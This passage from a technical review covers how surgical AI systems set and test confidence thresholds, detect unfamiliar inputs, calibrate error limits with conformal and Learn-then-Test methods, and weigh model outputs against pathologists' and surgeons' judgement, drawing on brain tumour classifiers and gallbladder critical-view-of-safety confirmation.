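The simplest detector is a pair of limits on the log-odds. The software applies the temperature correction to the model's log-odds, adds the shift for local disease frequency and compares the result with an upper and a lower limit, such as 4.6 and −4.6 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. In the lymphoma example, the corrected value of 1.7 is no longer extreme, so the slide belongs with the uncertain cases. The software has to make the comparison before any rounding, because 0.996 and 0.99999 both round to 1.00 at two decimal places, although their odds differ by a factor of about 400.

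Limits alone cannot show when a model's high confidence is unjustified. An ensemble can help if the software keeps each network's output and measures the spread between them. The layer could then flag any case in which the combined result is extreme but one network gives a much lower probability or a different label. Sturgeon has four networks, each trained on a different part of the data, but it reports only the scores of the most confident one. If three networks gave one tumour type a probability of 0.6 and the fourth gave another type 0.97, Sturgeon would report 0.97 for the second type, with no trace of the disagreement. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* describes a more informative design for MRI scans. Each of five networks produces a distribution of plausible probabilities for every point in the scan, and the software combines the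 five distributions. This can distinguish cases where all the networks are unsure from cases where they are confident but disagree.

Classifiers with the same gaps in their training data can still agree on a wrong answer. Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues (2025) ran Sturgeon alongside two other methylation classifiers that use different methods in *ROBIN*. All three were trained on the data behind the same early reference set, so none could identify tumour types that specialists had defined since.

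An out-of-distribution score addresses that gap by measuring how unusual the input is, whatever label the classifier gives it. PICTURE is the main example in brain surgery. According to HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence tool can differentiate glioblastomas from CNS lymphoma* (2025), it estimates uncertainty with Bayesian inference, a deep ensemble and a normalizing flow. Bayesian inference treats a network's weights as ranges instead of fixed numbers, so one slide yields a spread of predictions. A normalizing flow is a network that learns how common different kinds of input were in training. It uses reversible steps to convert a slide's features into a point in a simple bell-shaped distribution, then calculates how probable that point is. An unfamiliar tumour should land in the sparse outer region and get a low probability, even if the classifier gives lymphoma a probability of 0.99.

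To set the cut-off for such a score, developers can run the detector on familiar slides kept out of training and find the value that only 1% of those slides score below. The detector will then flag about one familiar slide in 100. Developers need a separate test to measure the share of unfamiliar slides it catches.

PICTURE's published results are enough to answer only part of that question. Pesheva reports an evaluation on 2,141 slides, both frozen and chemically fixed, with tests at five hospitals in four countries. The slides had already been collected, and the researchers describe use in operating rooms as a future step. PICTURE also identified samples of 67 types of central nervous system cancer that were neither gliomas nor lymphomas. That figure shows the breadth of the test but gives no detection rate, because a detector could recognise at least one sample of every type and still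 miss many others.

Pesheva writes that PICTURE distinguished the two tumours more than 98% of the time and that this level held in five independent patient groups. HealthDay reports areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.989 overall and between 0.924 and 0.996 in the five groups. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random tumour of one type above a random tumour of the other, so it does not show how often an output of 0.99 is right. Most of the samples came from white patients, so the researchers want further tests in other populations.

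Software or staff can check the input's quality before anyone relies on the output. For gallbladder video, software can test for smoke, blood on the lens and whether the triangle is in view. For a frozen section, it can test focus, folds and the amount of tissue. For sequencing, the share of tumour in the sample matters most. In Vermeulen and colleagues' retrospective study of 44 children's operations, pathologists had estimated that share at below 50% in six and around 50% in another five. In Deacon and colleagues' study, staff took three pieces from different parts of the tumour, and a neuropathologist examined a quick smear made from tissue next to each piece and advised which piece to sequence.

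A persistence check holds back an output until it has stayed beyond the limit for a set time. In video, this removes brief errors caused by a passing instrument or a puff of smoke. It does little to stop a steady mistake, because successive frames show the same anatomy. In sequencing, the machine reads more DNA every minute, so a later score uses new evidence. Deacon and colleagues found that Sturgeon tended to misclassify cases with too much confidence and to change its answer partway through sequencing. Updating the score every five minutes and requiring the same answer three times in a row would stop some of these errors but delay the result by ten minutes. Waiting does not always improve the answer, however. The classifiers correctly labelled one chordoma, a rare tumour of the skull base and spine, during the operation but labelled it as normal tissue after 24 hours.

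The delay should apply only to outputs that encourage the surgeon to go ahead. If the probability of a complete CVS suddenly drops, the surgeon needs to know at once.

Running these detectors together produces more false flags than running any one of them. If five detectors each independently flag 2% of ordinary cases, together they will flag almost 10%. Developers therefore need to test the detectors together as well as individually.

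### How often confident tumour labels were right

Sturgeon was an early live test of a confidence limit in brain surgery. In 2023, Vermeulen and colleagues chose a limit of 0.95 after calibrating the scores with temperature scaling. They first tried it on simulated sequencing of children's tumours that had a clear reference diagnosis. At the equivalent of 25 minutes of sequencing, raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 cut wrong answers from 2.0% to 0.5% but increased the share of runs with no answer from 2.7% to about 14%.

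The team then ran Sturgeon during 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals, 20 on children and five on adults, and had each result within 90 minutes. Eighteen results were correct, and the other seven did not reach the confidence threshold. Of those seven samples, four contained too little tumour, one was of a tumour type missing from the reference data, and two came from unusual cases.

All 18 confident answers were correct, but the sample is small. If the true error rate were 15%, the chance of getting all 18 right would be about 5% (0.85^18). The live results therefore cannot rule out an error rate near 15%.

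Recorded data give a closer estimate. On 415 public sequencing runs, Sturgeon gave 260 answers with a confidence of 0.95 or above. Eight were wrong (3.1%), which is within the 5% that the 0.95 limit suggests. Four of the eight came from one tumour sample, so the runs were not fully independent. If preventing one error is worth 1,000 checks, checking every one of these answers would still be worth about 31 times the effort.

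Later evidence is mixed. Deacon and colleagues tested their three classifiers during 50 operations in Nottingham without telling the clinical teams the results. In 38 cases, at least two classifiers gave a confident answer within an hour of sequencing. They found Sturgeon overconfident, which may partly be because they set its confidence threshold at 0.8 instead of 0.95. The Dutch group now uses Sturgeon in routine care, according to *Real-time nanopore methylation and genomic profiling for pediatric cancer*, a conference abstract on the website of Oxford Nanopore, which makes the sequencer. *How 'Sturgeon' guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology*, by Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, reports that the result usually supported the surgeon's plan and sometimes changed it, and that patients had fewer repeat operations. These findings suggest that Sturgeon is useful, but they don't establish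 how often a prediction with a score of 0.95 is right.

Tests of other sequencing methods during surgery are also small. *Neurooncology* describes a validation of Rapid-CNS2, a related method, on 301 samples. The researchers sequenced only 18 of them during surgery.

Hetairos, a newer model that assigns tumours to 102 subtypes from ordinary stained slides, has a much looser definition of high confidence. Jin, Shmatko and colleagues (2026), in *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model*, count any prediction above 0.5 as high confidence. These predictions were 88% accurate at the hospital that supplied the training data and 87% accurate elsewhere. A German Cancer Consortium press release, *AI Diagnoses Brain Tumors in Minutes Instead of Weeks* (DKTK, 2026), describes these predictions as having a high degree of certainty, yet about one in eight was wrong. Half of the high-confidence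 errors at the first hospital were mix-ups between closely related tumours, which might not change the operation.

Hetairos became less confident on unfamiliar data. At outside hospitals, the share of high-confidence predictions fell from 70% to 55%, while their accuracy hardly changed. A fixed confidence threshold is much safer with a model that behaves this way than with one whose confidence stays at 0.9 however difficult the case is.

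Jin and colleagues did not use Hetairos to guide surgery. For ten months they ran it alongside routine diagnosis and kept its predictions from the neuropathologists. The model analyzes tissue fixed in formalin and embedded in wax, so results usually arrive one or two days after the sample. The 12 minutes in the headline comparison cover only the computing, and the model's performance declined on frozen sections.

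| System and limit | Test | Confident answers that were right | Highest error rate still plausible, if cases are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon, 0.95 | 25 live operations | 18 of 18 | 15% |
| Sturgeon, 0.95 | 415 recorded runs | 252 of 260 | 5.5% |
| Hetairos, 0.5 | 210 new cases, after surgery | 120 of 133 | 15% |

The last column gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. None of these results comes close to the 0.1% error rate that would justify dropping a check when an error is 1,000 times as bad as doing the check.

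### Showing confident outputs or checking them

These systems mostly use confidence to decide which outputs to trust. Sturgeon gives no diagnosis below its confidence limit. Jin and colleagues suggest sending Hetairos's low-confidence cases for molecular testing first, and PICTURE flags tumours it was not trained on. If a model is confident but wrong about a sample that resembles its training data, none of these rules will stop the result. A layer that checks confident outputs would hold a 0.99 lymphoma result until a pathologist has looked at the slide, because the surgeon could end the resection based on that result.

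A hospital can do both. *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy* (Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch group's workflow, in which a pathologist combines Sturgeon's result with the frozen section before the surgeon uses it. Vermeulen and colleagues had suggested that such a review could make a limit as high as 0.95 unnecessary, since the pathologist also weighs the slide, the patient's history and the tumour's location. A pathologist can therefore use a 0.8 result that would be unsafe to send straight to the surgeon, so the right limit depends on who sees the output.

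Review also adds fairly little work or delay. The pathologist is already examining the frozen section, and Eelkman Rooda and colleagues write that surgeons rarely stop to wait for a diagnosis. They keep removing tumour while the analysis runs, so the result only has to arrive before they reach a dangerous boundary. Early studies found that the result changed the surgeon's strategy in roughly 10 to 20% of cases, although Eelkman Rooda and colleagues warn that hospitals may be adopting the method faster than strong evidence appears. If pathologists are short of time, the results that would change the surgeon's strategy are the ones to check most carefully, because a wrong one would turn the surgeon away from a correct plan.

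In gallbladder surgery, a dangerous output is more likely to agree with the surgeon's plan than to contradict it. The surgeon already intends to clip, and a false confirmation removes a reason to hesitate. A flagging layer that checked only surprising outputs would miss this error. The layer needs to check only one output per operation, at a planned pause before the first clip. Checking every frame with a high-confidence prediction would be impractical.

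## Setting the threshold so that errors stay below a stated rate

A confidence limit of 0.95 keeps errors below 5% only if the model's probabilities are accurate above that limit, and few surgical teams have enough cases to show that they are. Developers can avoid relying on the probabilities by choosing an acceptable error rate, then using labelled cases to find a threshold that meets it. The model's score then only has to rank cases by how trustworthy they are, so 0.66 may be a sound threshold for one model while 0.99 is too lenient for another.

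### Answering fewer cases

This is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers when its score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. The main tool of selective prediction is the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases accepted as the threshold is lowered. Sturgeon's simulated runs at limits of 0.8 and 0.95 give two points on such a curve, with fewer answers and fewer errors at the stricter limit.

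Lowering coverage reduces the error rate only if errors are concentrated among the low scores. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays the same, and abstaining discards answers without making the remaining ones safer. If a shortcut or an unfamiliar tumour leads to wrong predictions with very high scores, the error rate can rise as coverage shrinks.

The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user set the error rate in advance. On a large set of everyday photographs, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Letting a model decide when to abstain is less dependable. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate language models often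 failed to abstain on medical exam questions.

A risk-coverage curve ignores what happens to the cases the model declines, so by that measure the safest model is one that answers almost nothing. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with a joint curve, which adds the model's errors on the cases it answers to the doctors' errors on the rest. The curve gives the model's error rate at full coverage and the doctors' error rate at zero coverage. The study was outside surgery and used recorded ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, with each examination read by about 14 of 66 doctors.

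The error rate was lowest between those two extremes. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, doctors read about a quarter of the cases, and the combined system scored about 4% higher than either the model or the doctors alone on a measure that counts both missed cancers and false alarms. Sending doctors more cases eventually made the results worse. The best coverage, meaning the share of cases left to the model, depended heavily on how the model estimated its certainty. It was 0.95 with one method and 0.6 with another.

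This supports the earlier warning that a reviewer's wrong reversals can cancel the benefit of a check. But Konuk and colleagues simulated the referrals from stored readings, and the doctor's answer replaced the model's. A pathologist who sees both the slide and the model's label might do better or worse. A conference reviewer also pointed out that the paper did not explain how roughly 14 readings became the single human answer.

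### Testing candidate thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for choosing a threshold that meets a stated limit. It needs calibration cases, which are labelled cases that played no part in training the model. Suppose a hospital wants no more than 5% of the tumour labels it accepts to be wrong:

1. The team chooses the error to limit, here wrong labels among the accepted ones, and its highest acceptable rate, α = 0.05.
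2. The team chooses δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit. Here δ = 0.10.
3. Before looking at the calibration labels, the team lists candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive.
4. At each threshold, the team counts the accepted cases and the errors among them. It then calculates how likely it would be to see that few errors if the true error rate were 5%.
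5. If that probability is no more than δ, the threshold passes and the team tests the next one. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

For right-or-wrong labels, the probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. With invented counts, the search might go like this:

| Threshold | Labels accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
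|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 | Pass |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 140 | 3 | 2.1% | 0.077 | Pass |
| 0.80 | 180 | 7 | 3.9% | 0.32 | Fail |

The team would keep the threshold at 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is still below 5%, but a model with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about a third of the time.

Fixing the order in advance makes the search more efficient. If the team tested all four thresholds in no particular order, it would have more chances to pass a bad one by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests, which lowers the cutoff to 0.025, and none of the four would pass. However, the ordered search can end at the first step. If the strictest threshold accepted only 30 cases, even a perfect record would give a probability of 0.21, which is too high to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore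 left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases when they tested the method on photographs.

The method can also limit several errors at once. In another test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues set an out-of-distribution cut-off and a classification threshold together. They limited the share of familiar images wrongly rejected to 5%, and the share of accepted images whose answers left out the right label to 1%. A hospital could test a tumour classifier and its detector for unfamiliar tumours together in the same way.

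### Limits that hold on average

Conformal calibration is a simpler way to set the threshold. To limit false confirmations in gallbladder surgery to 10%, developers take the calibration videos that experts judged insufficient and sort them by the model's score. The SAGES training set has 495 such videos, so they add one, multiply 496 by 0.9, round up to 447, and use the 447th lowest score as the threshold. The system confirms only videos that score above it.

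The count of 496 includes one extra video, the next patient's. If that video is also insufficient and resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 496 places in the ranking. Of those places, 49 are above the threshold, so the chance of a false confirmation is 49 / 496, or 9.9%.

That figure is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, but they have only one. With 495 videos, almost half of the possible sets would give a threshold whose true false-confirmation rate was above 10%, usually by no more than two or three percentage points. With only 30 videos, the excess can be larger, and about 4% of sets would give a true rate above 20%. If δ is 0.10, Learn then Test instead ensures that at least 90% of possible calibration sets give a threshold that meets the limit. This requires a stricter threshold or more cases.

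Conformal methods for limiting an average error rate originally assumed that a stricter threshold could never increase that rate. This holds for the share of insufficient videos that are falsely confirmed, but the share of accepted labels that are wrong can rise when a stricter threshold removes mostly correct labels. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends average limits to such errors, provided that adding or removing one case would change the result very little.

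*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) compared the two kinds of limit on stored CT scans. The model outlines organs, and the goal was for it to miss no more than 10% of an organ on average across patients. With 25 calibration cases, the conformal method met this average limit, but the model still missed more than 10% of the worst-affected organ in 17.4% of cases. In some cases it missed nearly all of the gallbladder or right kidney. With a high-probability method, the model missed more than 10% of an organ in at most 1.0% of cases, for any organ that had a working threshold.

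Even the stronger guarantee limits the error rate only across many patients. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, states that its guarantee does not apply to individual images. A surgeon therefore cannot conclude that a particular patient has a 90% chance of being safe.

### When new patients differ from the calibration cases

Both methods assume that future patients come from the same population as the calibration cases and that the model does not change. If the hospital updates the model or starts treating a different kind of patient, the guarantee no longer holds, and neither change would trigger a warning.

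Adhikary and colleagues tested thresholds from one collection of CT scans on another. The average share of the organ missed rose above the 10% limit for seven of the 12 organs, including the duodenum, where it rose from 6% to 30%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, which labels the whole scan as adrenal gland. Similarly, a surgical system could meet a limit on false confirmations by never confirming anything, but it would then be useless.

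Recalibration on 25 scans from the second collection gave usable thresholds for six organs, but even 100 scans did not give one for the gallbladder. In the ultrasound study, a threshold chosen at familiar hospitals sent too few cases to doctors at unfamiliar ones, although the combined system still did better than either the model or the doctors alone. A hospital that adopts a surgical model should therefore expect to label some of its own cases before it relies on the supplied threshold.

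A guarantee can also be valid but too imprecise to be useful. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted where an instrument would move next in recorded pituitary operations. Their intervals had to span more than 100 degrees to contain the true direction 70% of the time. Without adjustment, the intervals for direction and distance were right together only about 45% of the time. Adjusting them for this joint requirement restored most or all of the lost coverage, but widened the direction intervals to 200 degrees or more. They calibrated on video from only six patients and tested on four, so these widths are uncertain.

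### A confirmation rule for gallbladder surgery

Xiang and colleagues applied these methods to the decision before the first clip. Their main model processes one frame per second and gives a probability that each of the three conditions of the critical view of safety is met. The software multiplies the three probabilities and converts the product to a log-odds score. If the model gives 0.90 that the triangle is clear, 0.85 that the lower gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, and 0.90 that only two structures enter the gallbladder, the product is 0.69 and the score is 0.79.

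To check that a high score persists, the software uses the lowest score of the last three seconds, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.1 in successive seconds count as 0.2. It confirms the view as soon as this minimum reaches the threshold. This happens only if the highest three-second minimum in the 90 seconds before the clip reaches the threshold, so the team calibrated the threshold on that peak. The error limit therefore accounts for repeated checks over those 90 seconds. It would not cover a system that monitored the whole dissection, because a longer recording gives more chances for a false confirmation.

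The team first tried standard conformal calibration with a 10% error limit. On the 300 SAGES test videos, this method falsely confirmed 25 of the 238 insufficient ones, or 10.5%, close to the intended rate. But the error rate was much higher where experts disagreed. The method falsely confirmed eight of the 39 disputed videos (21%), compared with 17 of the 199 that none of the three experts had accepted (9%).

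### Why errors gather in disputed videos

Xiang and colleagues explain this with a model of the expert panel. They imagine that some number of the 20 experts in the pool would accept each video, and that the three who rate it are a random draw from the pool. A video counts as sufficient if at least two of the three accept it. The panel's likely verdict then follows from the number of experts who would accept:

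| Experts of 20 who would accept | Chance that the panel accepts | If the panel rejects, chance that one of the three accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 80% | 91% |

The two percentages rise together. A model that could judge exactly how many experts would accept a video would find the largest number of sufficient videos by confirming those with the most support. When the panel rejects one of these, the video is usually disputed. By the team's first theorem, this holds in general, because among all rules with the same average rate of false confirmation, the rule that confirms the largest number of sufficient videos also confirms the largest number of disputed ones.

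The second theorem concerns models that differ only in the amount of random noise in their scores. A very noisy model falsely confirms insufficient videos almost at random. As the noise falls, the model stops confirming views that nobody would accept. But an average limit of 10% still allows the same number of errors, so the threshold becomes more lenient and more of the errors involve disputed videos. In the SAGES training set, 27% of insufficient videos were disputed. If the overall rate stays at 10% and the false confirmation rate for undisputed videos falls from 6% to 3%, the rate for disputed videos has to rise from 21% to 29%.

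The empirical evidence that more accurate models do worse on disputed videos is weaker than the proof. Across 11 models tested on the training videos, accuracy and false confirmations of disputed videos had a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. On the test videos, a less accurate second model, which also used earlier frames, confirmed 12 disputed videos, while the main model confirmed eight. The second theorem allows this because the two models differ in more than noise.

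It is also possible that some disputed videos are safe and that the three experts drawn from the pool were unusually strict. Xiang and colleagues estimate that most of the whole pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos confirmed by a model about as accurate as theirs, but only 23% of those confirmed by a perfect model, so this explanation becomes more plausible as models improve. In the eight test videos, however, the panel's majority found a specific fault. In five, the experts did not see two and only two structures entering the gallbladder, and in three the triangle was not clear. These do not look like harmless disagreements, because an unidentified third structure could be the common bile duct.

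### Giving disputed videos their own limit

The team's remedy, certified confirmation, uses Learn then Test to find one threshold that meets several limits. The team set both α and δ to 0.10. The limits cover false confirmations among all insufficient videos, among disputed ones, and within six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. Another limit covers premature confirmations, where the software confirms a sufficient video before most experts can see all three conditions in a frame. The search keeps the most permissive threshold at which every group passes.

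Disputed videos determined the result. With 135 of them for calibration, the binomial test allows at most eight false confirmations, because a ninth would raise the probability from 0.07 to 0.12. The final threshold was a score of 0.66, which happens to correspond to a product of about 0.66, so three conditions at 0.87 each would just reach it. Few videos stayed at that level for three seconds, even though it is far from extreme confidence.

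Experts' votes are needed only during calibration. In the operating room, the software applies the same threshold to every patient, so it doesn't need to identify the cases experts would dispute. Other corrections worked less well on the training videos. Making the overall limit hold with high probability still resulted in false confirmations in 18% of disputed videos, and counting disputed errors 5 or 11 times as heavily resulted in 16% to 19%.

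The team fixed its code, models and thresholds before downloading the test labels, then evaluated the main model on the test set once:

| Test videos | Number | Confirmed under standard calibration | Confirmed under the certified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, disputed | 39 | 8 (21%) | 2 (5%) |
| Insufficient, accepted by no expert | 199 | 17 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
| Sufficient, confirmed on time | 62 | 22 (35%) | 6 (10%) |
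| Sufficient, confirmed too early | 62 | 7 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| All confirmations | 300 | 54 | 15 |

Two errors in 39 is encouraging, but the true rate could still be above 10%, since the upper 95% bound is 15%. The formal guarantee also doesn't fully apply, because the team calibrated with scores from five versions of the model, videos from the same hospital are not independent, and the test set had a smaller share of sufficient videos than the training set (21% compared with 29%).

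The protection held when Xiang and colleagues left each vendor or country out of calibration in turn. The certified rule falsely confirmed about 5% of the disputed videos in the omitted groups, compared with 21% under standard calibration. One vendor's equipment may have been an exception in the main test, where the rule falsely confirmed five of that vendor's 36 insufficient videos.

### Whether a surgeon could use it

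The certified rule set a stricter threshold than standard calibration and reduced confirmations from 54 to 15, but about half were wrong under both rules. Under standard calibration, 25 of the 54 confirmations were of insufficient videos, compared with seven of the 15 under the certified rule.

The limit applies to the share of insufficient videos that are wrongly confirmed, but a surgeon needs to know how often a confirmation is right. Insufficient videos outnumbered sufficient ones by almost four to one, so even a 3% error rate among them made nearly half of the confirmations wrong. LGNet's lymphoma labels had the same problem. The team also tried to limit the share of confirmations that were wrong, but no threshold met even a 30% limit on the training videos.

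The rule is therefore not ready for use before clipping. In 100 operations like those in the test, the surgeon would see about five confirmations, two or three of them false. In the other 95 or so, including most of those with a good view, the surgeon would be asked to check again, and surgeons would probably learn to ignore the request. More specific advice would help, but the version that names the missing condition identified each condition as missing in only 43 to 57% of the videos that lacked it. Xiang and colleagues do not claim that the rule is clinically useful in its present form, and no surgeon has used it. They describe it as a second check that should prompt surgeons to check for themselves.

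A 10% limit is also lax for an error that could contribute to a bile duct injury. A 1% limit would need at least 230 disputed calibration videos, even if the model confirmed none of them.

Better models could confirm more of the sufficient videos. The main model ranked a sufficient video above a disputed one only 69% of the time, and it identified the individual conditions less accurately than the best SAGES entries. The team estimates that a perfect model could confirm about two-thirds of sufficient videos under the same 10% limit on disputed ones, though the test votes are compatible with a range of 39 to 81%.

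All three authors list an affiliation with Xiangshu MedTech, a company in Hangzhou, and declare no competing interests. They kept their own record of when they locked the protocol, with no outside timestamp. They plan to release the code and scores when the peer-reviewed version appears, and outside researchers could then repeat the analysis. This matters more than usual because the result depends on eight videos under one rule and two under the other.

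The separate limit for disputed cases works with any model that produces a score, so other developers can already adopt it. They need to keep each expert's vote when they label the videos, because the majority verdict alone does not show which cases were disputed.

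## Detecting conflict between the AI and other clinical guidance

A threshold uses only the model's score, so it cannot catch a confident mistake that a pathologist or surgeon would notice. A conflict check also uses their judgement. A disagreement counts as a conflict only if it would change the next surgical action. If the model labels a tumour glioblastoma and the pathologist calls it a slower-growing glioma, the surgeon will usually continue either way, and the final diagnosis can settle the difference. If the pathologist calls it lymphoma, the surgeon would normally stop, so the layer should flag the conflict.

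Some conflicts are about facts, such as whether a sample is lymphoma, and more evidence can settle them. Others are about what to do. For example, a model may correctly label the cystic duct before the surgeon has met a guideline's other conditions for clipping it. More images won't resolve that conflict, because a clinician has to judge whether the guideline fits the patient.

### Putting the sources in comparable form

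The software can compare two sources only if it knows what each implies for the next step, when it applied, what it covered and how far to trust it:

| Source | Example | Time | Scope | Measure of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's view | The critical view of safety (CVS) is complete | Just before the clip | What the camera and instruments reveal | How often video reviewers agree |
| Pathologist | Glioma on frozen section | When the slide was read | The piece of tissue sampled | Error rates for each diagnosis |
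| Imaging | Scan suggests glioblastoma | Days before surgery | The whole tumour | Error rates for similar scans |
| Visible landmarks | A third structure enters the gallbladder | The current frame | The visible field | Agreement with expert labels |
| Guideline | Pause before clipping | Version and date | The operations it covers | Strength of the recommendation |
| Second model | 0.90 probability of lymphoma | When it ran | The labels it can give | Calibration, and overlap with the first model |

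Some apparent conflicts arise only because the AI and the other guidance assess different moments in the operation. Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026), in *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, compared a commercial video-analysis platform with expert reviewers. The platform tended to mark the critical view of safety (CVS) as incomplete if the surgeon dissected even slightly further after dividing a duct or artery. This may be why it matched the experts on the "two and only two structures" condition in only 71% of videos, compared with about 90% for the other two conditions. During live surgery, the layer should compare judgements from the same moment and discard an output once the surgeon has dissected further.

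The AI and other guidance also often conflict because they assess different tissue or consider different diagnoses. The frozen samples in the LGNet study were between 2 and 15 mm across, so a slide can show normal brain while the scan correctly shows a tumour. A model that can only predict lymphoma or glioma will also conflict with a pathologist's diagnosis of metastasis. Zhang and colleagues trained another version to separate lymphoma from everything else. At outside hospitals it recognised 98 to 100% of lymphomas, but labelled 15 to 20% of the other samples as lymphoma.

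### Combining evidence by odds

When two sources disagree about a diagnosis, Bayes' rule shows how far each should move the probability. Suppose the scan and history put the odds of lymphoma at 1 to 9. The AI result is 50 times as likely if the tumour is lymphoma as if it is not, and the pathologist's reading is 20 times as likely if it is not. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Evidence so far | Odds of lymphoma | Probability |
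|---|---|---|
| Scan and history | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| AI result added (multiply by 50) | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| Pathologist's reading added (divide by 20) | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |

The pathologist's reading has changed the likely diagnosis, but the 22% chance of the other diagnosis is still too high to ignore. For a surgeon who had to decide immediately, stopping would make sense only if removing brain tissue needlessly were more than 3.6 times as harmful as leaving a glioma behind. Usually the surgeon can get more evidence before deciding.

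Real readings can change the odds by much less than a factor of 20. At the first outside hospital in the LGNet study, the model labeled 86% of lymphomas and 9% of gliomas as lymphoma, so a lymphoma label multiplies the odds of lymphoma by about 10. One experienced pathologist missed 27% of the lymphomas and read 98% of the gliomas correctly. A "glioma" reading from this pathologist divides the odds by only 3.7, while a "lymphoma" reading multiplies them by 46. A colleague with one year's experience missed more than half the lymphomas, so that colleague's "glioma" reading divides the odds by just 1.7. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, a lymphoma label from LGNet and a "glioma" reading would leave a 23% probability of lymphoma with the experienced pathologist and 39% with the junior one. A layer that gave every pathologist the same weight would not account for this difference.

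These calculations assume that the sources are independent given the diagnosis, so that among patients with lymphoma, or among those with glioma, a mistake by the model does not make a mistake by the pathologist more likely. This is doubtful when both examine the same slide, because a badly frozen section can mislead both. Suppose the AI and the pathologist had both favoured lymphoma, by factors of 50 and 20. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors would give odds of 111 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If the pathologist tends to err on the same slides as the model, the second opinion might add a factor of only 2, and the probability would be 92%.

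The calculation can also count the same evidence twice. The starting odds already include the scan, but a pathologist who has seen it may lean towards glioma partly because of it. A pathologist who sees the AI's label first may also lean towards that label. Recording the pathologist's reading before displaying the AI output prevents this. A hospital with enough past cases can avoid assuming independence by finding those in which the model predicted lymphoma and the pathologist diagnosed glioma, then counting how many were lymphoma.

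### Why agreement between similar models proves little

A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because the two can make the same mistakes, just as the networks in an ensemble can. The clearest measurements of this come from language models outside surgery. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the majority vote was wrong, some model had usually picked the correct answer.

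*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different AI forecasters. By the standard formula for averages, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, close to the paper's figure of 1.3.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 public models represented chest radiographs internally. Models whose representations agreed more with the others' were no more accurate. Three models built for medical images were among the four most accurate and also among the four that agreed least with the rest. Because the study compared internal representations rather than final diagnoses, it bears only indirectly on a second opinion in surgery.

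Choosing different models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of language models that differed in how they appeared to generate answers. Majority votes by these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups chosen without that measure. For a brain tumour, a DNA test is likely to be a better check on a slide-reading model than a second slide-reading model, because it uses different evidence. Disagreement between similar models is still worth flagging, but their agreement shouldn't cancel a pathologist's flag.

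### How LGNet and pathologists did together

Zhang and colleagues also combined LGNet with each of eight pathologists, using an extension of a method their group had developed for stomach cancer. *A deep learning model and human-machine fusion* (2022) gives the original version, which takes a weighted average of the two probabilities:

combined probability = α × p(model) + (1 − α) × p(pathologist)

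The weight α depends on the pathologist's and the model's uncertainty, which is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and falls towards zero at either extreme. Pathologists rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the software converted to probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 to account for overconfidence. The model's probabilities had no such limits.

In the lymphoma example, this formula strongly favours a confident model. If the model gives lymphoma a probability of 0.99 and the pathologist is sure that the tumour is glioma (scored as 0.2), the model gets 90% of the weight and the combined probability is 0.91. With a cut-off of 0.5, any model output above 0.8 would override even the most certain pathologist. LGNet's version used a six-point scale, so its exact numbers may differ.

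On stored slides, combining LGNet with pathologists' diagnoses mainly reduced false lymphoma labels. At the first outside hospital, LGNet alone mislabelled 22 of 251 gliomas as lymphoma. When the team combined it with diagnoses that pathologists had revised after seeing its output, the number fell to between 6 and 13, depending on the pathologist. LGNet alone recognised 42 of the 49 lymphomas and the combinations recognised 37 to 43, so some combinations missed more lymphomas than the model did.

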